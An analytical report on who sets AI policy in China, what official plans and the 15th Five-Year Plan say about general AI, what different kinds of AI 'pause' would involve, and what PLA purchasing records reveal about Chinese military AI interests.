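# China's military, surveillance and factory AI priorities, and whether China would pause general AI development

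## Who sets AI policy in China and what a pause would mean

The Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs (the party-state) steer AI development in China through plans, subsidies, regulation and state ownership, while private companies build most of the leading models. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported in *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) that the core industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025 and had more than 6,200 companies. Officials want the technology in factories, police work and the armed forces. It is unclear whether they would also hold back the most capable general systems for safety, and the usual question, "would China pause AI?", leaves open who would decide and what would stop.

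### The bodies in charge

The Party has final authority. Xi Jinping, its general secretary, heads the Politburo, which has some two dozen senior officials, and its smaller Standing Committee. The Party has commissions above the government ministries and committees inside them. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide from mid-2026, Sheehan writes that the upper tier gives direction and approval, while the ministries and agencies below write almost all the binding rules. Xi has not put one lieutenant in charge of AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Cai Qi, his chief of staff, oversees internet control and ideology; Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and science; He Lifeng oversees finance and trade talks with the United States; and Zhang Guoqing oversees industry.

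The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the large development plans. Its two main AI plans are the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and the AI+ initiative of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, society and government.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, carries out much of the leadership's AI policy. After ChatGPT exposed a gap with the United States in late 2022, the leadership apparently told the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across ministries. It never announced this, but the NDRC has been listed second on major regulations since 2023. The commission now helps restrain AI as well as promote it. In November 2026 one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, said it was speeding up legislation to supervise AI models over their whole life cycle, as the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới reported in *Trung Quốc dự định ban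 hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses and technical standards. The science ministry funds major projects and advises the leadership on where the technology is heading.

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates online content and data. Developers must file generative AI services with the CAC before offering them to the public. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, turns the CAC's rules into tests. It also co-published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks including loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The police enforce network security, and the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities.

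The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party and has its own channel to the leadership. Since 2018, "rapid response groups" under the Central Military Commission have looked for commercial breakthroughs in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an and passed them to military users. These groups are one part of military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work.

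China has people who can test advanced models, many of them in state-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but they lack the power to stop one. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, is a network of existing organisations and does no testing of its own. Asia Society finds that no single Chinese body combines expertise in the risks of the most advanced models with authority over the ministries, the police and the military. An order to halt training would therefore probably have to come from Xi or the Standing Committee.

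Private companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent have some influence over the rules that govern them. In April 2023 the CAC proposed requiring developers to ensure that all training data and output were true and accurate, a standard nobody could meet. Scholars objected in print, Baidu and others lobbied quietly, and the CAC softened the final version three months later, as Singer and Sheehan recount in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). The state also puts pressure on companies. After DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began screening the company's investors, and some of its staff reportedly surrendered their passports.

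Singer and Sheehan see a pattern in such episodes, in which leaders loosen control to let companies grow when they feel behind, as they did after ChatGPT, and tighten it when they feel strong, as they did in the crackdown on technology firms between 2020 and 2022. If that is right, Beijing would be more willing to restrain AI when it feels confident. But the pattern is based on three shifts in eight years, and the earlier restrictions mostly concerned content and corporate power. Singer and Sheehan also think the current mix of a confident AI sector and a weak economy makes the next shift hard to predict.

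### From a central directive to a district subsidy

The AI+ initiative shows how an order from the central government leads to spending. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The State Council made the NDRC the coordinator and told every region and department to adapt the programme to local conditions.

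Sector plans followed. The NDRC and National Energy Administration issued their energy plan, *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), two weeks later. The factory plan, available in English from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

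Guangdong, the southern manufacturing province, published its own three-year plan in October 2025. State-owned capital and enterprises there earmarked over 20 billion yuan for AI projects by 2027, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025), and the province promised "computing vouchers" that cut a company's bill for computing time. Chengdu had started a voucher pilot in 2023. The NDRC and other ministries put vouchers into a national policy in December 2024, and other places then set up their own schemes, Tom's Hardware reported.

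At the city level, Shenzhen aims to have over 100,000 square metres of space by 2027 for "one-person companies", which have a single owner who relies on AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the city's Longgang district proposed grants of up to 10 million yuan for such companies in March 2026. The district built its draft measures around OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and cited a recent central government report in support of them. Companies acted immediately, with Moonshot co-hosting a district event where its engineers installed OpenClaw for free and gave out trial access to the company's own version, and Tencent and MiniMax launching rival products.

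Central agencies, however, had repeatedly warned about OpenClaw's security risks, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. According to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*, the centre had no unified policy and seemed to tolerate local experiments, while reportedly warning state bodies against installing the tool on work devices. Local officials gain by showing zeal for a national slogan, so a district's subsidy for a technology is poor evidence of what the Politburo wants from it. Figures reported to the centre need similar care, because MIIT helps to run the campaign whose results it announces. In December 2026 it announced that over 30% of large industrial enterprises were using AI, as reported in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай*.

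### What the terms cover

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as matching faces or spotting flaws on a production line. General-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, does many. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. In official Chinese texts, *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field, but the word is now used loosely. *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), from the US government's broadcaster VOA, applies it to AI in general.

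A frontier model is a general model at or near the highest capability of its time. China's commerce and science ministries gave one concrete marker in October 2026, when they proposed export controls on the core technology of large models that reach any one of three thresholds: 10²⁶ elementary calculations, 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or a set standard of world-leading performance. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains the draft, which covers transfers abroad and does not cap training in China.

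Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so a government cannot recall one after its release. Pretraining, the stage that builds a model's basic abilities, takes a great deal of compute (the chips and computing time used to train and run models), so most proposals for halting AI start with large training runs.

The Chinese word for safety, *anquan* (安全), covers protection from both accidents and deliberate harm, so translators must choose between "safety" and "security". In AI regulation it also covers the political security of the Party. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, examined the standards that apply to generative AI from November 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. Ten of the 17 companies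 that had signed an industry pledge on AI safety in December 2024 contributed to the standards, and Colville concludes that the pledge also puts political security first.

His evidence is strong on the requirements a model must meet to reach the Chinese market, but weaker on the concerns of the engineers who signed the pledge. Sheehan finds that over roughly the past two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have broadened their focus to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and loss of human control. A Chinese official who promises *anquan* may be referring to any of these concerns, or to a supply of chips that foreigners cannot cut off.

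### Four different acts

In the strict sense, a pause is a deliberate halt to training more capable general AI. But people use the word for at least four things, and the Chinese government could accept one and refuse another.

In a unilateral halt, China would order its developers to stop regardless of what other countries did. Existing rules are poorly suited to this because CAC filing controls only which services reach the public, so a company could presumably keep training a model it never released. The life-cycle legislation the NDRC envisages would also cover earlier stages of development, including data and compute. The larger obstacle is the disadvantage to China of stopping alone while American companies continue.

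A verified mutual halt would remove much of that disadvantage, since rivals would stop together and check on one another. But it requires much more infrastructure: shared thresholds, people who can evaluate models, and access to the systems. Asia Society argues that both governments lack institutions with the necessary mix of skill and authority. Access is also a sensitive issue, because when Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety without examining it, officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology.

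In a slowdown, development would continue at a deliberately lower pace, for instance with longer testing between models. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from a slowdown that Beijing hadn't chosen, caused by a shortage of computing power. Zhipu expected to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but fell behind schedule. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, in force from 19 November, could push the release into 2027, according to a Reuters source cited by VOA. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

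Limits on particular dangerous systems are the least demanding kind, because they leave general development untouched. In mid-2026, Asia Society could point to only one concrete understanding on AI between China and the United States, and it was of this kind. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

None of the four needs to interfere much in the near term with what the state already wants from AI. A camera that matches faces or a robot arm that welds car bodies does not depend on AGI. The overlap between the state's priorities and general AI development grows as ministries and factories come to rely on agents, which improve when the general models they are built on improve.

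### Inferring intentions in a closed system

China's leaders deliberate in secret. Sheehan, whose map of the bureaucracy is among the most detailed in English, warns that parts of the map are informed speculation because outsiders can see little of the internal politics and turf wars.

Chinese officials publish statements for a purpose. The State Council's AI+ document was meant to mobilise people. It was addressed to provincial governments and ministries, and ended with an instruction to strengthen "propaganda and guidance" so that society would join in. Xi's call in July 2026 for "secure and controllable" AI was meant to reassure. He made it in a speech to an international conference in Shanghai, where he also launched a new cooperation body and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far. Outsiders can't tell from either text what the Politburo would do if safety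 and speed conflicted.

CSET points out that private AI companies may have different motives from the state where they are headquartered. A Chinese founder may talk about AGI to attract investors, or avoid the subject out of concern about censors.

Nine kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each leans in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it tends to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
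| Official plans and speeches | Declared priorities | Authors want to mobilise officials or reassure foreigners |
| Purchasing records | What army and police units tried to buy | Secret contracts are missing, and a tender is no proof of a working system |
| Field data, including robot counts and leaked software | What is in use | Researchers see only the places and files they can reach |
| Company conduct | Where money, staff and compute go | Public statements flatter investors and avoid offending censors |
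| Regulation | What officials are willing to restrict | Enforcement can lag behind the text, and private instructions leave no trace |
| Surveys | What scientists and the public think | Respondents may guard their answers, and opinion does not set policy |
| Historical precedents | How Beijing treated other risky technologies | Cases are few and the stakes differed |
| Game theory | What a state would do given certain payoffs | The answer depends on payoffs that the modeller assumes |
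| Replies to proposals for a slowdown | Beijing's public position | A reply may be a bargaining move |

Political scientists partly address this problem by giving more weight to costly signals, which CSET defines as pledges or actions that would harm a government politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. Xi risks very little by giving a speech about safety. Ordering a developer to shelve a finished model when it had the chips to run it and customers waiting would require a substantial sacrifice, and would be far better evidence of willingness to stop. But even a government that sincerely wanted a mutual halt would lose ground by stopping first, so China's failure to stop so far is little evidence of whether it would agree to stop together with others.

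## What official plans ask for

Official plans direct money and careers inside China, and they show what officials have orders to deliver. They are weak evidence of what China's leaders would give up under pressure, because a plan is easy to issue. The five central texts that matter most here date from 2017 to 2026. Most of their detailed instructions concern spreading AI through the economy and government. Each text mentions general AI only in a phrase or not at all.

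### From industry size to applications

The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its main goal was to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its numerical targets were for the size of the core AI industry: 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Xinhua put the industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. By that figure, it passed the 2030 target five years early, though officials may have changed what they count as "core".

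The science ministry took charge of carrying out the plan. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, the state spent only about $300 million on its much-advertised AI "megaproject", which ended up funding dozens of small research projects. Beijing's priorities at the time were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving vehicles and industrial automation. The plan listed general AI as a subject for basic research, as a topic in mathematical models and theory.

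The Politburo took up the phrase in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. In the official summary of its meeting, it told officials to create an "innovation ecosystem" and to attach importance both to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time the top leaders had used the term. The summary included no deadline or figures and put no ministry in charge.

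Two years later the emphasis was on applications. In April 2025, Xi chose AI as the topic for one of the Politburo's study sessions, which are held nearly every month. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes the state broadcaster's headline, which called for self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". Xi named China's advantages as plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a huge market. He wanted officials to support the technology with tax incentives, government purchasing and intellectual property policy, among other tools.

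The passages Rinehart quotes do not mention general AI, and he concludes that China's race is to embed AI throughout its economy as fast as possible. The session is good evidence that Xi put applications first, but weaker evidence that he had decided against anything more ambitious, since a government can push today's tools into factories while its laboratories work on the next ones.

### What the 70% and 90% targets count

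The State Council's AI+ Opinions of August 2025 set deadlines for the application-oriented approach, including that China should become a "smart society" by 2035. They name six fields for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and global cooperation. Governance includes police work, and the State Council wants AI used for "public security early warning" and for identifying information online. Factories also have their own plan.

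The Opinions do not mention general AI. The closest passage supports basic theory, new model architectures and the "iterative enhancement of model capabilities". Another calls for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. Neither passage includes a number or a date. The numerical targets are for adoption, above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, and they are hard to interpret.

The Chinese text uses the same term for both years, *yingyong pujilü* (应用普及率), roughly the rate at which an application has come into general use. The rate covers "new-generation smart terminals, intelligent agents, etc." Official translations and summaries vary. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) mentions terminals and agents, while CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) mentions only terminals. Elsewhere in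 the Opinions, the State Council lists smart terminals such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearable devices.

The State Council gave no starting figure and did not say whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or devices. It also did not say whether owning a device is enough or whether somebody must use the AI in it.

These choices can decide whether China meets the target. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 households and 100 companies, 750 households own an AI phone and 40 companies use agents. Adoption is 75% among households, which passes the 2027 target, but 40% among companies. If officials pool the two groups, it is 72%. The industry ministry puts AI use among large industrial enterprises at over 30%. That would be less than half the 2027 target if the target were measured across those enterprises, but the Opinions do not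 specify this.

Local governments have adopted the targets anyway. In its AI+ action plan of December 2025, Chongqing, a municipality in the south-west, promised an adoption rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the country, and 80% by 2027. It had not yet published any measurement of its rate. Its later plan, the Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the national target of 90% for 2030 but leaves the adoption rate for 2025 blank. The city says it will build a system to monitor key AI indicators in line with national arrangements.

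Chinese planners label targets as either "binding", which governments must meet, or "anticipatory", which they expect to reach largely through the market. In the Chongqing plan, 11 of the 13 indicators are anticipatory, including the adoption rate. The two binding ones require that, by 2030, illegal information make up no more than 5% of training data and at least 90% of what models generate pass content checks. Missing the adoption target is therefore less risky for a Chongqing official than missing the censorship targets.

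None of these figures measures how capable a model is. A phone with a simple voice assistant might add as much to the count as an agent that can write complex software, and a laboratory that built AGI but kept it in-house would add nothing. Officials could probably reach the 90% target with existing models if they were generous about what counts, so a halt to larger training runs would not in itself stop them. A halt could still make the target harder to reach if companies are waiting for more reliable agents before they buy.

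### General AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

Five-year plans are the broadest statements of Chinese economic policy, and ministries and provinces write their own plans to match. The national legislature passed the outline of the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short essays by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo of Asia Society writes in the same collection that AI has gone from one priority among many to "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation".

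The *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists 20 main indicators, none of which is about AI. The closest are research spending, which should grow by more than 7% a year, and the core digital industries, which should grow from 10.5% to 12.5% of GDP. Both targets are anticipatory rather than binding. The eight binding indicators cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production.

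General AI appears in the chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. The planners want to encourage innovation in agents, robots and several other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The brain science entry in a separate list of scientific projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". EUCLERA's text gives no deadline or budget for either.

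The planners use stronger language for other technologies than for general AI. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China has pledged "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. In the EUCLERA translation, the corresponding phrase is "unconventional measures", and the planners apply it to chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes in the next section, where they promise to "strengthen strategic technology deployment". The planners did not attach their phrase for an emergency effort to general AI, but the list is open-ended and advanced AI needs chips, so the difference should not be exaggerated.

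The annual government work report, which the premier delivers to the same legislative session, did not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, infers in the DigiChina collection that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, worth including in a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a one-year plan.

The plan also has a section on AI risk, which calls for risk management over a system's whole life, early warning and emergency response, but includes no limit on training. In the chapter on new industries, the planners propose to explore "trigger-based regulation". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that under this approach regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She finds a similar stance in China's treatment of generative AI. Trigger-based regulation would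 suit harms that start small and visible, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, because it might be too late to intervene by the time the harm was obvious.

### AGI or general-purpose AI?

*Tongyong* means "general" or "universal", and *rengong zhineng* means "artificial intelligence". Together they are the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but they are equally natural Chinese for "general-purpose AI". English-speaking analysts have used both readings. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 plan used the same phrase, so this can be right only if the phrase meant something else there or was too marginal to count. Triolo also reads the phrase as AGI. Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and says that it refers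 to the tool's uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually emphasise human-like intelligence.

If the phrase means AGI, the Chinese state officially aims to research human-level AI, and a foreign government that proposes a halt is asking Beijing to drop that aim. If it means general-purpose AI, the state has asked for better versions of the models behind chatbots and agents, which the AI+ programme needs. Beijing might then lose fairly little by giving up superintelligence, which no plan lists as a goal.

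Under either translation, the state wants more capable general models, and a low enough cap on training would hinder their development. The choice of translation therefore matters less for a pause on large training runs than for a limit set far above today's systems, which would constrain China little if its planners only want good general-purpose tools.

The phrase in the 2023 readout is better read as general-purpose AI than as AGI. ChinaTalk points out that party media usually clarify a major policy announcement afterwards. A couple of months after the meeting, an opinion article in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the readout and distinguished "specialized" AI from *tongyong* AI, meaning systems that can do several tasks. It said *tongyong* AI was in its "early stages". But people everywhere were talking about AGI in the months after ChatGPT came out, so someone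 in the Politburo's circle probably connected it with the phrase.

The wording of the Five-Year Plan is more ambiguous. Right after the phrase on general AI, the planners call for the coordinated development of "general-purpose large language models" and models for particular industries. The adjective is presumably *tongyong* again, in its everyday sense, which supports Costigan's translation. But Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so when the planners wrote of exploring pathways towards general AI, they probably had in mind a system beyond the current ones. The "brain-inspired" project also looks more like a search for a new kind of intelligence than an attempt to build office products.

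Four months later, the Chongqing Municipal Government used the phrase in its own plan. It wants its General AI Research Institute to work on *tongyong rengong zhineng* that can generalise across domains, learn and evolve by itself and make "value-driven" decisions. That is much closer to AGI than to a versatile chatbot. But the applications the plan lists are ordinary: emergency services, health care, education, transport, finance and home appliances. The city also expects the institute to help foster "one-person companies". Officials there don't seem to have felt a need to choose between the two meanings.

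Some funding for general AI followed the Politburo's 2023 readout, but the computing target was small. ChinaTalk reports that the industry ministry included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of around 100,000. The ministry is unlikely to have set such a small target if it thought the Politburo was ordering a race to AGI.

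The gap in ambition has since narrowed. The Chongqing Municipal Government aims for a fivefold increase by 2030 in the AI computing power it can allocate. It also encourages clusters of 10,000 chips and lists the hardware to link 100,000 as a research priority. The national plan calls for feasibility studies on very large clusters. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina collection that the finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20% price advantage in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. These measures don't show what the phrase means, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run millions of customer-service agents.

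I think the phrase meant general-purpose AI in 2023 and probably has a broader meaning in the 2026 plan that includes something like AGI as a research direction. Even Costigan thinks Beijing has acknowledged AGI as "a worthwhile pursuit for researchers". Whichever translation is right, the published plans contain no large, dedicated AGI project.

### What plans leave out

Plans most reliably show what officials are rewarded for, and those rewards can defeat the plan's purpose. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China describes how local governments raced to build data centres to hit digitalisation targets, often without regard to local power supply or demand for computing. The new plan is meant to bring that construction back under central control. Counting data centres to judge China's appetite for advanced AI would therefore have partly measured local officials' career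 incentives.

The plans also leave many decisions to companies. The Five-Year Plan promises leading enterprises more freedom to choose their technical approach when they work on state projects. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, describes the document in the DigiChina collection as "long on aspirations and short on specifics". A developer can pursue AGI with its own money without violating a plan that directs it to support industry, and the state can benefit from the result even if it never requested the work.

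A plan's omission of general AI is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent to it. The AI+ Opinions omitted general AI in August 2025, but the Five-Year Plan included it seven months later. The Opinions also don't list defence among their six fields, which doesn't mean the PLA has no interest in AI. Both omissions are unsurprising because the document is about civilian adoption.

Leaving AGI out of an adoption plan is only weak evidence that leaders are indifferent to it. Suppose indifferent leaders would leave it out 95% of the time, and committed leaders 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the second should be high because the plan is about adoption. Someone who thought indifference and commitment equally likely before reading the plan should then put the probability of indifference at about 58%.

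Published plans are even weaker evidence about secret programmes. A leadership that wanted to build AGI covertly could issue the same plans China has issued, with the same targets for phones and factories. If the programme were very large, its purchases of chips and electricity would be harder to hide, and so would its hiring of top researchers.

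## Military AI in purchasing records and doctrine

China's civilian AI plans don't cover the armed forces, but the PLA advertises many of its smaller purchases to attract commercial suppliers. CSET has collected thousands of these notices. Most of the AI that PLA units ask for does one kind of task, such as recognising a submarine by its sound, and doesn't require anything close to AGI. Some units also want general models, including DeepSeek's, so the PLA has a stake in how fast those models improve.

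### What the PLA means by intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe military modernisation as three overlapping stages. Mechanisation brought in machinery, informatisation brought in networks and data, and intelligentisation brings in AI. The PLA is now working on the last two together. It uses "intelligentized warfare" to mean war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions, weapons and logistics.

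*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this idea to two concepts in PLA doctrine. In "system destruction warfare", the PLA would try to paralyse an enemy by striking the networks, sensors and command systems that connect its forces. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find weak points in these systems and direct strikes at them. Both concepts depend on having better information than the enemy and acting on it sooner.

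The American armed forces divide targeting into six steps: find the target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and a moment, strike, and assess the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps, and a few concern the last. In a hypothetical submarine hunt, one algorithm would clean up a faint sonar signal, another would compare it with known vessels, and a third would combine it with data from other sensors to estimate a position. A decision support system would then show a commander the options. PLA units have asked for all these kinds of tools, and suppliers can build each one without a general model.

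The PLA is interested in decision support because it doubts the judgement of its own officers and hopes that machines will make up for their weaknesses. Some units want systems that read news, social media and business data to forecast unrest or political tension abroad. Others want help with quick tactical decisions. One request is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

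Drone swarms need software of this kind because the aircraft must share data and divide tasks faster than a human could direct each one. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's military parade in September 2025 focused on unmanned vehicles and autonomous combat aircraft. Exercises are better evidence than a parade, which shows only that the hardware exists. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, said in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) that PLA drills that year had included AI for recognising targets and allocating fire, as SANA, Syria's state news agency, reported.

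For electronic warfare, PLA units want AI to detect and jam satellite communications, and algorithms to resist enemy jamming. For cyber operations, they have asked for software that searches for intruders, lures them into decoy systems and traces them to their source. They have also asked for AI to test encryption methods, apparently including one the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

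The PLA also treats the perceptions of an enemy's soldiers, leaders and public as a domain of war. One unit asked for a deepfake system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages, build a searchable library and swap people's faces in videos. Other units wanted language models to profile the targets of influence campaigns, or simulations of how a message spreads through a social network. The studies cover logistics less, but CSET's 2021 study found that predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, was among the PLA's main uses of AI.

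### Three studies of the purchasing records

The 2021 study *Harnessed Lightning*, by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, is now mainly of historical interest. It identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. The researchers sorted these contracts by hand into seven categories of use and checked the result with an AI research assistant, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*. AI or autonomy accounted for about 1.9% of public PLA contracts between April and November 2020. *Harnessed Lightning* concluded that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American armed forces.

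McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied who wins military AI contracts. They used keywords and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, and checked a subset by hand. The notices named 1,560 winners. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

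*China's Military AI Wish List* covers the same two years but looks at what PLA units asked for. It uses more than 9,000 requests for proposals, its term for tenders, requests for quotations and announcements of planned purchases. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to help identify the AI-related documents, and then to translate them and extract the details. They read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals of the documents they analysed. They gave no totals by military task because many requests were vague or covered several tasks, so any "emphasis" they report on ships or satellites is their judgement rather than a count.

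| Study | Documents | Period | Sorting | What it can't show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSET's 2021 study | 343 AI contracts from over 66,000 records | 2020 | By hand, with an AI check | Anything since ChatGPT |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model, part checked by hand | Whether the products worked |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 requests for proposals | 2023–2024 | Keywords and a language model, large subset read by hand | Whether anyone delivered or adopted the products |

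The figures of 343, 2,857 and 9,000 do not measure growth in purchases, because they count different kinds of documents and the later studies define AI broadly. McFaul and colleagues count any notice that *may* involve AI-enabled systems, the hardware for them, or the collection and labelling of data, but exclude medical systems. One project can also generate several requests before it leads to a contract.

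The best measure of growth is the 2025 study's comparison of May to December in each year, which avoids a gap in the notices from early 2023. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249. The study reports this as a 16% increase, but its own figures give 20%. Their total value rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million. The PLA's public purchases of AI were growing steadily, but these numbers don't suggest a crash programme.

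### Who wins, and what the contracts are worth

The top contract winners are state-owned companies and universities with long-standing military ties. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", public universities that work closely with the PLA, won 114 between them. One of the academy's institutes has worked on algorithms to detect magnetic anomalies, which would probably help with advanced sensing.

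However, 243 of the 338 repeat winners are companies that don't describe themselves as state-owned. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The one with the most contracts was iFlytek Digital, a speech and language company that won 20, including one for a decision-support system.

| Type of winner | Value of contracts | Average contract |
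| --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The state sector therefore receives a larger share of the money than of the contracts. The division between state and private suppliers is also imperfect, because McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own disclosures. They say many of the "private" suppliers almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

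Civilian universities also take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public contracts for military AI in 2023 and 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that links many sensors to many weapons. Others involved tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. These contracts are examples of military-civil fusion, though McFaul and colleagues could not tell whether that policy caused the pattern or companies simply found the work attractive. A public contract can lead to private, invitation-only ones with better margins.

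The 2,090 award notices that included a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. A Washington consultancy, the Long Term Strategy Group, put all PLA procurement in 2024 at $158 billion, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. On those figures, the AI contracts in the notices would be less than 0.2% of the total. They are also far below the $1.6 billion a year that CSET estimated for 2020. The PLA is unlikely to have cut its AI spending by more than four-fifths in those years, so most of it is probably missing from the public notices.

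### What secrecy removes

None of the studies includes classified documents, and the public documents are not representative of the classified ones. PLA units publish requests mainly to reach companies that have not worked for them before, so the sample will contain too many small experiments and commercial products, and too few weapons. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Many of the projects they did find had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting and expected some projects to fail.

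Secrecy probably also makes private companies look more important than they are. If state-owned companies do most of the classified work, as their history suggests, their share of all contracts would be larger than their share of the published ones.

Readers also have to take some of the evidence on trust. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and the study omits references to specific documents because they are sensitive. Its researchers offer to answer questions about sources, but outsiders can't easily check whether a quoted request is typical. The 2021 team, by contrast, put its contract data online.

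The purchasing records are good evidence that the PLA wants AI for a wide range of tasks. Like the published plans, they provide very little evidence about whether there is a secret programme to build general AI, because no unit would advertise one to new suppliers.

### DeepSeek and other general models

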